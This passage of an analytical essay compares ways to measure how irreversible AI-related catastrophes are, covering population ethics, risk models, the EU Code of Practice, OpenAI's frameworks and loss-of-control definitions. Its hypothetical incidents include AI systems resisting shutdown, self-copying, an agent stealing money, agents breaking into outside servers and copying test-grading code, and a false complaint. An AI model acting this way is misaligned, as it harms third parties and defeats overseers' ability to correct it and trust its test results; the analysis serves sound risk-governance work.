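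A large fall in expected value isn't always a permanent loss. In another of Greaves's cases, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in constant torment. They leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would in extinction. Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence to exclude such cases. One way to apply it is to ask at every later date how good the rest of the future looks. After 2200 it looks as good as it ever did, so the loss isn't permanent, even though the harm is about as severe as a harm can be.

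### What counts as value

The figure of half for the comfortable regime depends on an ethical view about what makes a future good, and other views give different figures. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Share lost in extinction | Share lost under the comfortable regime |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live | 100% | 50% |
| Count only people alive now | 100%, of a far smaller total | Close to 0% |
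| Weigh suffering 12 times as heavily as happiness | None: a gain | None: a gain |
| Count AI successors, with a 30% chance that they thrive | 70% | Anything from a gain to nearly 100% |

The first row is the total view in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people. If the eight billion people now alive have an average of 40 years left, they together have 320 billion years of life remaining. If Earth kept supporting that many people for 500 million years, the future would contain 4 × 10¹⁸ years of life, so people now alive would account for less than a ten-millionth of the years lost to extinction.

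*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study of public attitudes, describes a rival view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive. On this view, the collapse, which kills 99% of people, would be about 99% as bad as extinction. The comfortable regime would do little harm to the people alive at the time, unless they value self-government for its own sake. On other views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and Greaves notes that their implications for extinction are less clear.

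For the third row, suppose the future holds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. With equal weights, it is worth 90. If suffering counts 12 times as much as happiness, it is worth 100 − 120 = −20, and extinction is an improvement. Now suppose the regime leaves 46 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. With equal weights, that future is worth 45, half the original value. With the heavier weight on suffering, it is worth 46 − 12 = 34, so the takeover raises the value of the future by 54.

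Greaves's inequality fails here. With α at 90%, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (−20) = −18. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −18, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. She warns that the definition works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, and that anyone who denies this needs another benchmark. Some people deny that extinction would be so bad for a different reason, the harm that humans do to animals.

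Whether AI successors count toward future value matters most for failures that involve AI. Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if our successors are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as we are. Even an AI that felt nothing might create beings with good lives. In the table, extinction means that humans die out and leave AIs behind, with a 30% chance that the AIs' future is as good as ours would have been. The expected loss is then 70%, which exceeds a 50% threshold but not a 90% one.

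The verdict on the regime can vary even more depending on whether simulated lives count and how happy they would be. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two ways of settling space. It assumes that an average star could support 300 million people on planets or, on an estimate of Bostrom's, computers running the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives. If simulated lives count as much as other lives, a regime that settled the galaxy but banned them would give up nearly all the value within reach, however content its citizens were. If most simulated lives would be miserable, the ban might do more good than anything else the regime did.

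*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the study of existential risk should accommodate many values and separate the ethics of extinction from the ethics of different forms of society. Separating them would help here because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree completely about the comfortable regime, and a single figure for future value doesn't show which question they disagree on.

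### How long the loss would last

A permanent loss also requires that nothing later would have cancelled it. Tarsney models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risks would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, when his model begins.

After that, he supposes, "exogenous nullifying events" can wipe out the difference the research made. Some of them destroy a civilisation that had survived, as a war might. Others fill the gap left by one that hadn't, as when another intelligent species evolves. Either way, the world from then on is as it would have been without the research. If such events come at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). For people who stay on Earth,

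expected benefit = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v is the value of civilisation per year, and T is the time when Earth becomes uninhabitable. If people settle the stars instead, value grows with the number of stars they have reached, n(t), each worth w a year:

expected benefit = p × ∫₀ᵀ [v + w × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

In this version, T is the time when the last stars burn out. Settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so n(t) grows roughly as the cube of time. Tarsney deliberately sets p very low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The results below are expressed as multiples of what the health programmes achieve.

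| Yearly rate of nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The research does more good than the health programmes if the annual rate is below about 1.35 in 10,000 with space settlement, or 1.2 in 100 million without it. Under more generous guesses, where p is one in ten billion and civilisation on Earth becomes a hundred times as valuable, the threshold without space settlement rises to 0.6% a year.

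Nobody knows the rate, and Tarsney argues for averaging over the possibilities instead of picking one figure. If someone gives a 99.9% probability to a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.1% to a rate of 1 in 1 million, the average benefit with space settlement is about 47,000 times that of the health programmes, and practically all of it comes from the less likely rate. Tarsney thinks this strengthens the case for working on the far future but leaves it open to a charge of fanaticism, because the conclusion depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The same objection applies to estimates of permanent loss.

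The same reasoning applies to a regime that isn't quite permanent. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 10,000 years on average, and that a free world would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sliding into something equally bad. The takeover stops making a difference once either event happens, so the two rates add up to 0.0011 per year, and the difference lasts only about 900 years on average. The size of the loss therefore depends on how long the free world would have lasted as well as on how long the regime lasts.

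### When the danger never ends

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a related argument against people who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In his simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century is worth v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each:

value of the future = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

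If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v ÷ r, which includes v for the century itself and the value of the future after it. The gain is therefore fr × v ÷ r = fv, so even removing all of this century's risk adds only the value of one century, whatever r was.

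Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable, but less so for pessimists, who think the risk is high. If each century's value rises in proportion to its position in the sequence, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2%, and half a century when it is 20%. If value is constant and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

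On Thorstad's argument, continuing danger reduces the amount of expected future value that extinction would destroy, but not the share. Extinction removes 100% of that value whether it is four centuries' worth or 999, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's inequality in both cases. An assessor who reports only the share would miss a roughly 250-fold difference in how much people stand to lose.

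The best reply open to the pessimist, Thorstad thinks, is that the danger will pass. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk stays high for N centuries and then drops to a low level. If S is the value of the safe future that follows, the cut in this century's risk is worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part never exceeds one century. The second can be large, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. With a 20% risk that falls to 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

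Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon or so completely. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. But some governments already represent 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would enlarge the group they care about by at most 20 times, which isn't nearly enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model attributes risk to consumption, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology, and that it assumes societies spend optimally. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

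Tarsney is a little more hopeful, saying that if there is a time of perils, it may well be over in 1,000 years. He still keeps the rate constant after that, partly because settling space protects people much better from asteroids than from hostile AI or engineered diseases. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model behind Thorstad's argument to more complicated patterns of risk and to effects that last for different lengths of time, so that one can test how much a conclusion depends on these modelling choices.

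Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by locking in a single authority able to manage every risk. A free world with a 20% risk each century has an expected value of four centuries. A regime that halves the value of every century but cuts the risk to 0.1% has an expected value of about 500 on the same scale, so its takeover would count as a eucatastrophe. The fixed figures for the comfortable regime rule this out, but anyone grading a real regime would have to estimate how safe the alternative was, and the regime's supporters would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger.

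A locked-in regime also might not look after the distant future. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could become locked in, but they think concern for the distant future is unlikely to be among them as long as people remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

### Losses that come in small steps

A threshold works best when the catastrophe is a single event with a date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that might not have a date. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, the dependence weakens, and people could lose their influence over the future without any AI seizing power.

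Suppose each step in this process removes 10% of the remaining expected value. One step might be a bank letting AI decide who gets a loan, and another might be a ministry ceasing to employ people to check its AI's advice. After seven steps, 52% of the original expected value is gone, and after 22 steps, 90% is gone. No single step comes near either of Greaves's thresholds, so an assessor who compares the world just before and after each step will report 22 modest losses and no existential catastrophe.

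Grading the whole process as one event counts the total loss, even if each step is small. One of Greaves's definitions allows this. It uses objective chances to compare expected value at two dates, so an assessor can set one date before the first step and the other after the last. But someone has to choose the dates. Bales makes a similar point about harms from AI, which can always be split more finely, for instance into Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's. If the pieces are small enough, none of them reaches the threshold, however large the catastrophe is in total.

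Adding up losses that assessors estimated separately may also understate the total. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment interact and do more damage than they would separately. A court that relies on AI may be easy to reform while newspapers and elections still work, but much harder once they don't. Assessors therefore have to raise their estimate of the share lost at the first step if the tenth step removes the means of undoing it.

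The measured loss also depends on what the observer expected beforehand. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a disempowered one is worth 5. For an observer who gave disempowerment a 10% chance, expected value falls from 90.5 to 5 when it happens, a loss of 94%. For one who gave it a 90% chance, expected value falls from 14.5 to 5, a loss of 66%. With a threshold of 90%, only the first observer would count this as an existential catastrophe. In a slow process, people have years to lower their expectations, and each time they do, the losses from the remaining steps appear smaller. An assessor can prevent this by measuring every step against expected value on one fixed date before the process began.

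## How laws, AI companies and incident scales grade reversibility

Official rules rarely specify just one of the four measures. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mixes two of them in one sentence. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs has to identify the "systemic" risks of its most capable models, meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely.

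Six further features count towards calling a risk systemic, such as how fast it can strike and whether it can set off other risks. One of the six is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which means the risk creates lasting changes that are permanent or "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". Because the Code joins these with "or", either a high recovery cost (effort and resources) or a long recovery time is enough. The loss of a forest that would regrow by itself in 200 years could qualify on time alone. The Code doesn't specify how much time or money is extraordinary.

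It refers to "changes" rather than harm, so it is unusually broad. Of the seven cases, the comfortable regime could qualify, and so could the published weights, even before anyone misuses them.

The Code's signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Reversibility can affect only whether a company adds others, such as risks to public mental health or from concentrated power, and it is one of six features with no stated weight. If the list of features is unclear, the Code tells companies to consider the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which doesn't mention reversibility.

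The Code also defines a serious incident as "resolved" when the company has taken steps to put the harm right, "if possible", and to deal with the related systemic risks. If a model's error kills twenty patients, the company can therefore resolve the incident even though the deaths are irreversible. The rule is sensible for closing a file, but a regulator who counted resolved incidents as reversed ones would overstate how much harm had been undone.

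### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Commission can add new uses of AI to the list of high-risk ones. In doing so it must consider, among other things, how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome with the technical solutions available. This criterion resembles recovery cost, which also counts only the tools and methods people actually have.

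Under the same article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Suppose a program wrongly cancels a family's benefits, and an official restores them the next morning with back pay. If the cancellation infringed a fundamental right, the outcome still doesn't count as easily reversible.

The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the reversibility criterion gives nearly every candidate the same result. Its main effect is probably to stop companies from arguing that a use is low-risk because a court could undo the mistakes later. The test in the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, whether repairs would take years, distinguishes between failures much better.

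### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI most closely tracks dangerous capabilities that create a risk meeting five criteria.

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can track the capability.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
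- **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

The "or" in the last criterion makes it easy to meet.

| | Harm arrives at once | Harm arrives slowly |
|---|---|---|
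| People can remedy it | Meets the criterion | Fails |
| People can't remedy it | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |

A sudden blackout meets the criterion even if power returns within a week, so OpenAI can track a capability even when the harm it threatens is reversible. The Code, by contrast, lists the speed of a harm and the difficulty of reversing it as separate features.

There may be a good reason for combining them. The definition says that the *harms* are inevitable, which suggests that what matters is whether anyone could intervene between the event and the harm. If a virus takes three weeks to spread and hospitals have enough vaccine, the deaths aren't inevitable. Without a vaccine, the three weeks don't help. If an attack wrecks a power grid in seconds, there is no time to use a remedy even if one exists. On this reading, the criterion covers whether people could interrupt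 the harm, much like persistence in Apollo Research's taxonomy, but not whether they could recover afterwards.

In practice, the severity criterion seems to separate the seven cases more than the other criteria do. The destroyed transformers, the pandemic, the collapse and extinction are clearly severe enough, and all four would plausibly meet the last criterion as well. The comfortable regime is as irremediable as a failure can be, but it fails on severity because it kills nobody and causes no financial loss. The published weights would count only through the harm someone might do with them. This is a rough test, because OpenAI grades capabilities rather than failures.

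OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as its own category partly because it poses a "potentially irremediable" risk, a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to follow. If a model could fully automate AI research, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Harm from a model that copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown sounds at least as hard to reverse. OpenAI places that ability in a lower category, for further research, because it thinks the ways such a model could cause severe harm are not yet well enough understood. An irremediable risk can therefore be left out of the top category if it isn't understood well enough to measure.

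OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed the five criteria. Meta's February 2025 version also uses the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable", so the two policies aren't independent evidence that this is the right test.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, though OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it. The newer document defines systemic risk without a criterion about remedies. It covers harmful manipulation, whereas the older one excludes persuasion because it doesn't fit the criteria. This difference is a little odd because slow changes in what people believe may be very hard to undo, yet only the document without a test for whether harm can be remedied includes them.

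### Deaths and dollars

The newer framework counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses in a single incident. These figures follow California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law also counts serious injuries towards the 50 and applies only to certain kinds of incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is hundreds of times higher than $1 billion.

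New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

None of these thresholds depends on whether the damage can be repaired. Suppose one AI failure floods warehouses and causes $1.2 billion of damage, which the owners repair within a year. Another starts a fire that destroys $800 million worth of paintings. Only the flood exceeds the $1 billion threshold, even though the paintings are irreplaceable.

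A threshold for deaths captures one kind of irreversible loss, and courts can count deaths more easily than lost options. But it puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same class as human extinction. Requiring a single incident also leaves out damage that builds up over many incidents. A hundred separate failures that cost $20 million each add up to $2 billion, but none comes near the damage threshold.

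SB 53 handles stolen weights in a similar way. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of a model's weights is on the list only if it results in death or bodily injury. The loss of secrecy isn't enough, even though nobody can reverse it.

### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be irreversible. The Code's test is whether people have lost the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework has used much the same test since September 2025. A loss of control that lasts only a few hours can meet this test.

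Bengio, who helped lead work on the Code, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Its 2025 edition used "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so a failure that engineers know how to end would not qualify.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, define loss of control in two ways. In their summary, the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted *outcomes*. In their introduction, the last condition is instead that the operator can no longer revert the *system* to an earlier safe state. Suppose an AI system helps to release a virus, and its developer then restores last month's version of the model. The system is back in a safe state, but the virus is still spreading. Under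 the second definition, the developer could say that it had never lost control.

Two other definitions focus on what the AI does. OpenAI's newer framework includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A bill Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 includes, among other things, any system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope.

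The definitions classify two small hypothetical incidents differently. In the first, an AI system ignores shutdown commands for two hours, until engineers cut the power and restore everything from backups. In the second, an AI agent steals $10,000 on its own initiative but stops when told to, and the bank reverses the transfer.

| Definition | Two-hour lockout | Reversed theft |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Loss of control | Not loss of control |
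| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Not loss of control | Not loss of control |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Not loss of control | Not loss of control |
| OpenAI's newer framework | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Senate bill | Loss of control | Loss of control |

A forecaster could, without contradiction, give loss of control a 90% chance under the Senate bill's definition and a 2% chance under the International AI Safety Report's. A survey that asks for the probability without defining the term will mix such answers. The broad definitions are more useful for spotting trouble early because they include failures that people can survive and study. The narrow ones are closer to the kind of failure that the first-critical-try argument is about.

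None of these definitions clearly covers the comfortable regime. If its rulers can direct and shut down the AI that keeps them in power, humans still control it, but everyone else has lost control of the rulers and may be unable to reach the off switch. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues touch on this problem when they distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* it. They draw a comparison with the Soviet Union, where people gradually gave up property and free speech to a system that came to exist mainly to preserve itself.

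### Warning levels

The same think tank proposes a scale for monitoring loss of control, modelled on warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs, even in tests |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
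| 4 | Widespread incidents, concealment by the AI and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work and harm is happening at scale |

The signs include deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts to acquire resources without permission. The scale also has a threshold past which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider loss of control "beyond reversible intervention". After that, people can't return systems to a safe state without destructive measures. Level 5 must be past the threshold, since corrections no longer work there.

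The phrase about destructive measures makes this a form of effective irreversibility. If a hospital can stop a runaway system only by wiping all its servers, the failure is past the threshold, even though the hospital can regain control and its loss of data is finite.

The lower levels mostly grade how common the warning signs are, which has little to do with how reversible any one incident is. If a single AI agent copied itself onto untraceable servers, the incident would at first look isolated and be rated Level 2, even though people might never find the copies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give a scale based on frequency time to work. They also warn that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

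### A severity scale with everything at the top

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A guide described each level for ten kinds of harm.

Only the guide's column on environmental damage explicitly grades harm by reversibility. Damage is reversible at level 1 and partly reversible at the upper end of level 2. Level 4 includes irreversible damage such as the extinction of a species. Level 5 is defined by scale instead, as continental or global devastation. The column on democracy also seems to take permanence into account, because it places an authoritarian takeover at level 4 and authoritarian lock-in at level 5.

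The other columns mostly measure the number of people affected, money or the extent of the damage. More than a million deaths is level 5, and so is a financial loss of at least $100 billion. Five of the seven cases get this top score. The transformers get it because of their $300 billion cost, the regime because of lock-in, and the pandemic, the collapse and extinction because of their death tolls. The deleted database, which staff restore in three days, scores 3 because of its $2 million cost, the same score as an accident that kills 99 people.

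In the survey's best-known result, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies take no further measures. For the concentration of power, the average was 18%. One expert may have had a permanent dictatorship in mind, and another a $100 billion loss that the economy would make up in a year or two, so nobody can work out from these percentages how much of the harm would be irreversible.

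Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equivalent. They suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that a separate survey could establish a better scale. Even that scale would need a second question about recovery, because a single number can't represent both severity and recovery.

### Remediability for the people affected

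Human rights assessments already cover whether a harm can be remedied. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed to the Council of Europe a method for assessing AI projects. It divides the severity of a harm into its gravity, the number of people it affects and its remediability, which is the ability to restore people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before.

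| Remediability | How hard the harm is to overcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | No real problem | Annoyance, time spent correcting information |
| Medium | Some difficulty | Extra costs, stress, minor ailments |
| Low | Serious difficulty, with lasting effects | Economic loss, property damage, loss of social trust |
| Very low | Perhaps impossible | Death, long-term illness |

This is a rough version of recovery cost without prices. The baseline is each person's earlier situation, and "equivalent" allows for a good substitute. For example, if an automated system wrongly evicts a tenant, a similar flat nearby might count as a remedy.

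The method also includes checking whether some groups would find the harm harder to overcome. If a benefits payment arrives three weeks late, it is an annoyance to someone with savings, but someone without savings could lose their home. The same failure can therefore have a different grade for each group, which an average for the whole population would hide.

If a project team can't address every harm at once, Leslie and colleagues want it to consider which harms would be harder to remedy later. They say the team should first try to avoid a harm, then reduce it, then restore the people affected, and compensate them only if the other responses are impossible or ineffective. This ordering separates repair from compensation, unlike the courts' test for irreparable harm.

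One weakness is that the method counts permanence twice. In its separate gravity table, degradation of people's dignity or health is "critical" if it is significant and enduring, and "serious" if it is temporary. An enduring harm therefore gets a worse score for both gravity and remediability. A team could avoid this by grading gravity as if every harm lasted equally long.

Grading whole types of harm works less well than grading particular harms. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven types by reversibility. Environmental harm is the least reversible, followed by damage to infrastructure and then physical or medical harm. Financial harm to individuals is the most reversible, because insurance, welfare or a new job can often make up for it.

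By this ranking, a collapsed bridge is harder to reverse than a death. Khan and Prithula recognise that minor injuries heal and deaths don't, and that an infrastructure failure becomes irreversible if it kills someone. But each type includes both reversible and irreversible harms, so its rank is a poor guide to any particular harm. Leslie and colleagues' table lists economic loss under low remediability, nearly the opposite of Khan and Prithula's rating. Both can be right, because a refund reverses a wrong charge within days, while a family that loses its farm may never get it back.

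### Two worked examples

Two more invented incidents show what an assessor would have to record. In the first, a company tests an AI agent with live internet access, and the agent sends food safety inspectors a false complaint about a restaurant. The inspectors lose a few minutes before discarding it as spam. The failure has high remediability on Leslie and colleagues' scale.

Suppose, though, that the company takes two months to notice what its agent did. If the inspectors had believed the complaint, they could have closed the restaurant for those two months, and a correction might have come too late to save the business. An assessor should therefore record how long the failure went unnoticed as well as how long the repair took. If the company then cuts off internet access for all its tests, that may prevent a repeat, but the assessor should count it as prevention rather than recovery.

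In the second, much larger incident, several AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into the servers of an outside software firm. They also change settings on their developer's computers and copy the private code that grades the test.

No single grade fits the whole incident. Engineers can restore altered settings within hours if they have a record of the old ones. Regaining confidence in a system after a break-in takes longer, because someone has to check what else the intruders changed. The developer can make the grading code secret again by deleting the copies, but only if they never left its computers. Otherwise, it can write new tests to replace the old ones.

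Recovery time would run until the developer and the software firm had finished those checks, which could be long after they stopped the agents. Recovery cost would include the engineers' work at both companies and any replacement tests, but not any damages the developer had to pay the firm.

Both incidents are hard to place on the think tank's warning scale. They begin inside a company's own tests, which suggests Level 1, but they affect outside organisations, which suggests Level 2 or higher. The inspectors and the software firm face the same repair whether or not the AI was taking a test.

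## Which failures count as irreversible under each measure

Most official rules and company policies mix the four measures, which makes it hard to tell how much depends on each one. Grading the seven cases on one measure at a time shows where the measures give different results.

To begin with, suppose a failure counts as effectively irreversible if:

- recovery takes more than 100 years,
- recovery costs more than one year of world output, about $111 trillion,
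- people lose more than half of their reachable options, or
- more than half of expected future value is gone.

For recovery time and cost, the grades assume that recovery means restoring what each failure took away: the secrecy of the published weights, world output after the pandemic, and people's ability to replace their rulers under the comfortable regime. The grades also assume that an option loses 1% of its reachability for each year people have to wait for it, that future value includes everyone who will ever live, and that publishing the weights adds a 2% chance of extinction.

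| Case | Recovery time | Recovery cost | Options lost | Future value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | No (3 days) | No ($2 million) | No (about 0%) | No (about 0%) |
| Destroyed transformers | No (3 years) | No ($300 billion) | No (3%) | No (about 0%) |
| Published weights | **Yes** (never) | **Yes** (no sum is enough) | No (1%) | No (2%) |
| Pandemic | No (15 years) | No ($50 trillion) | No (14%) | No (about 0%) |
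| Collapse | **Yes** (500 years) | **Yes** ($500 trillion) | **Yes** (99%) | No (5%) |
| Comfortable regime | **Yes** (never) | **Yes** (no sum is enough) | **Yes** (90%) | No (50%) |
| Extinction | **Yes** (never) | **Yes** (no sum is enough) | **Yes** (100%) | **Yes** (100%) |

"Yes" means effectively irreversible. Four of the seven failures are irreversible when measured by recovery time, and the same four are when measured by recovery cost. Three are irreversible when measured by options, and only extinction is when measured by future value.

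The grades for the database, the transformers and extinction are hard to dispute, but those for the other four cases depend on choices that a careful assessor could make differently.

- **Published weights.** By output, both recovery time and recovery cost would be zero. The 1% for options treats life with the file public as nearly the same as life with it secret. Without that judgement, the release removes every combination of options in which the file stays secret, which is half of them and exactly at the threshold. The 2% for future value is the assumed chance of extinction, which would have to exceed 50% to change the verdict.
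- **Pandemic.** Recovery time and cost cover only output, because nobody can bring back 800 million people. The 14% assumes that every option has to wait 15 years for the old economy. Counting each person's options separately, and all of the dead people's as lost, raises it to about 23%. The loss of future value is 10% if only people alive now count.
- **Collapse.** The 99% for options depends on the discount. At 0.01% a year instead of 1%, the loss is about 10%, and the verdict changes. The loss of future value rises from 5% to about 99% if only people alive now count.
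- **Comfortable regime.** By output, recovery time and cost are zero. The 90% counts combinations of a political system and a way of living, and counting them separately gives less than 1%. The loss of future value equals the threshold without exceeding it.

### Lower thresholds

| Measure | Lower threshold | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 25 years | None |
| Recovery cost | A tenth of world output ($11.1 trillion) | The pandemic becomes irreversible |
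| Options | A tenth | The pandemic becomes irreversible |
| Future value | A tenth | The comfortable regime becomes irreversible |

The verdicts based on recovery time are the same for any threshold between 15 and 500 years, partly because none of the invented cases happens to take, say, 60 years to recover from. The verdict on the regime based on future value is much more sensitive to the threshold, and any lower threshold changes it. The collapse kills 99% of humanity but still counts as reversible by future value, even at a threshold of a tenth.

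Lowering the options threshold changes the verdict for an assessor who counts every combination equally, and so records a loss of half, but not under the published weights, which give a loss of 1%.

### The order between the two ends

The deleted database is the most reversible failure on every measure, and no failure is less reversible than extinction, but only if recovery means restoring what the failure took away, not just output. The five cases in between rank differently depending on the measure.

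| Measure | From most to least reversible |
|---|---|
| Recovery time | Transformers, pandemic, collapse, then weights and regime tied |
| Recovery cost | Transformers, pandemic, collapse, then weights and regime tied |
| Options | Weights, transformers, pandemic, regime, collapse |
| Future value | Transformers, pandemic, weights, collapse, regime |

The rating of the published weights changes most from one measure to another. Recovery time and cost depend only on the file's secrecy, the one thing lost, and nobody can restore it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies the actions of AI agents by how far someone can undo them, gives a smaller example. After an agent deletes a public message, the people who read it may still know what it said. Options and future value also cover everything else, nearly all of which is intact on the day of the release.

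The collapse ranks differently across the measures because they have different time horizons. Industrial society would take about twenty generations to return, so a discount rate of 1% a year makes the loss of options almost total. Under the future-value measure, the delay hardly matters, and nearly all the loss comes from the 5% chance that recovery never happens.

The regime, by contrast, removes half of the future's value however long the future is, so it ranks as worse than the collapse when measured by future value. The collapse is slightly worse when measured by options, because people under the regime can still live in many different ways.

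### What follows from what

Recovery time and recovery cost classify these seven cases the same way, but neither implies the other. A burnt forest that regrows by itself in 200 years has a long recovery time and almost no recovery cost. A worldwide reconstruction could cost $120 trillion and take ten years.

One inference does hold. Using the definition of reachability from Krakovna and colleagues, people can reach any state s by first returning to the baseline and then going on to s. Therefore

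R(now, s) ≥ R(now, baseline) × R(baseline, s)

If the full baseline is three years away, its reachability is 0.97, so people can't have lost more than 3% of their options. A large loss of options therefore implies that the baseline is hard to get back to.

**A failure can make the baseline unreachable without causing a large loss of options.** Naiff and Goel give formulas for both measures, which can produce very different results. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted states and a failure rules out only the baseline. The baseline's unreachability is 1, the maximum, while the loss of options is 1 in 1,000. The published weights are close to this.

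**Output can recover without future value recovering.** Suppose a government takes emergency powers during the pandemic and never gives them up. World output returns to its old level after 15 years, but if the government is as permanent as the comfortable regime, half of future value is still lost.

**A vast amount of future value can be lost without output falling.** Under the comfortable regime, half of future value is lost this way, and the loss can be larger. If people slowly died out while AI systems that feel nothing kept running the factories and building more, output might rise every year as the number of people benefiting from it fell to zero.

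**The future can also lose expected value while people keep all their options.** Suppose the future will be good only if voters retire the AI that governs them, which they can do at any election but almost certainly never will. Reachability is still at its maximum because it depends on what people could achieve if they tried, but expected value is low because it depends on what they will probably do.

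### Combining the measures

*CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring the risks of AI systems, produces a single number that a regulator could use to rank failures. The number is a weighted average of a score for likelihood and impact and five other factors, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1, and an organisation can keep the defaults or choose its own.

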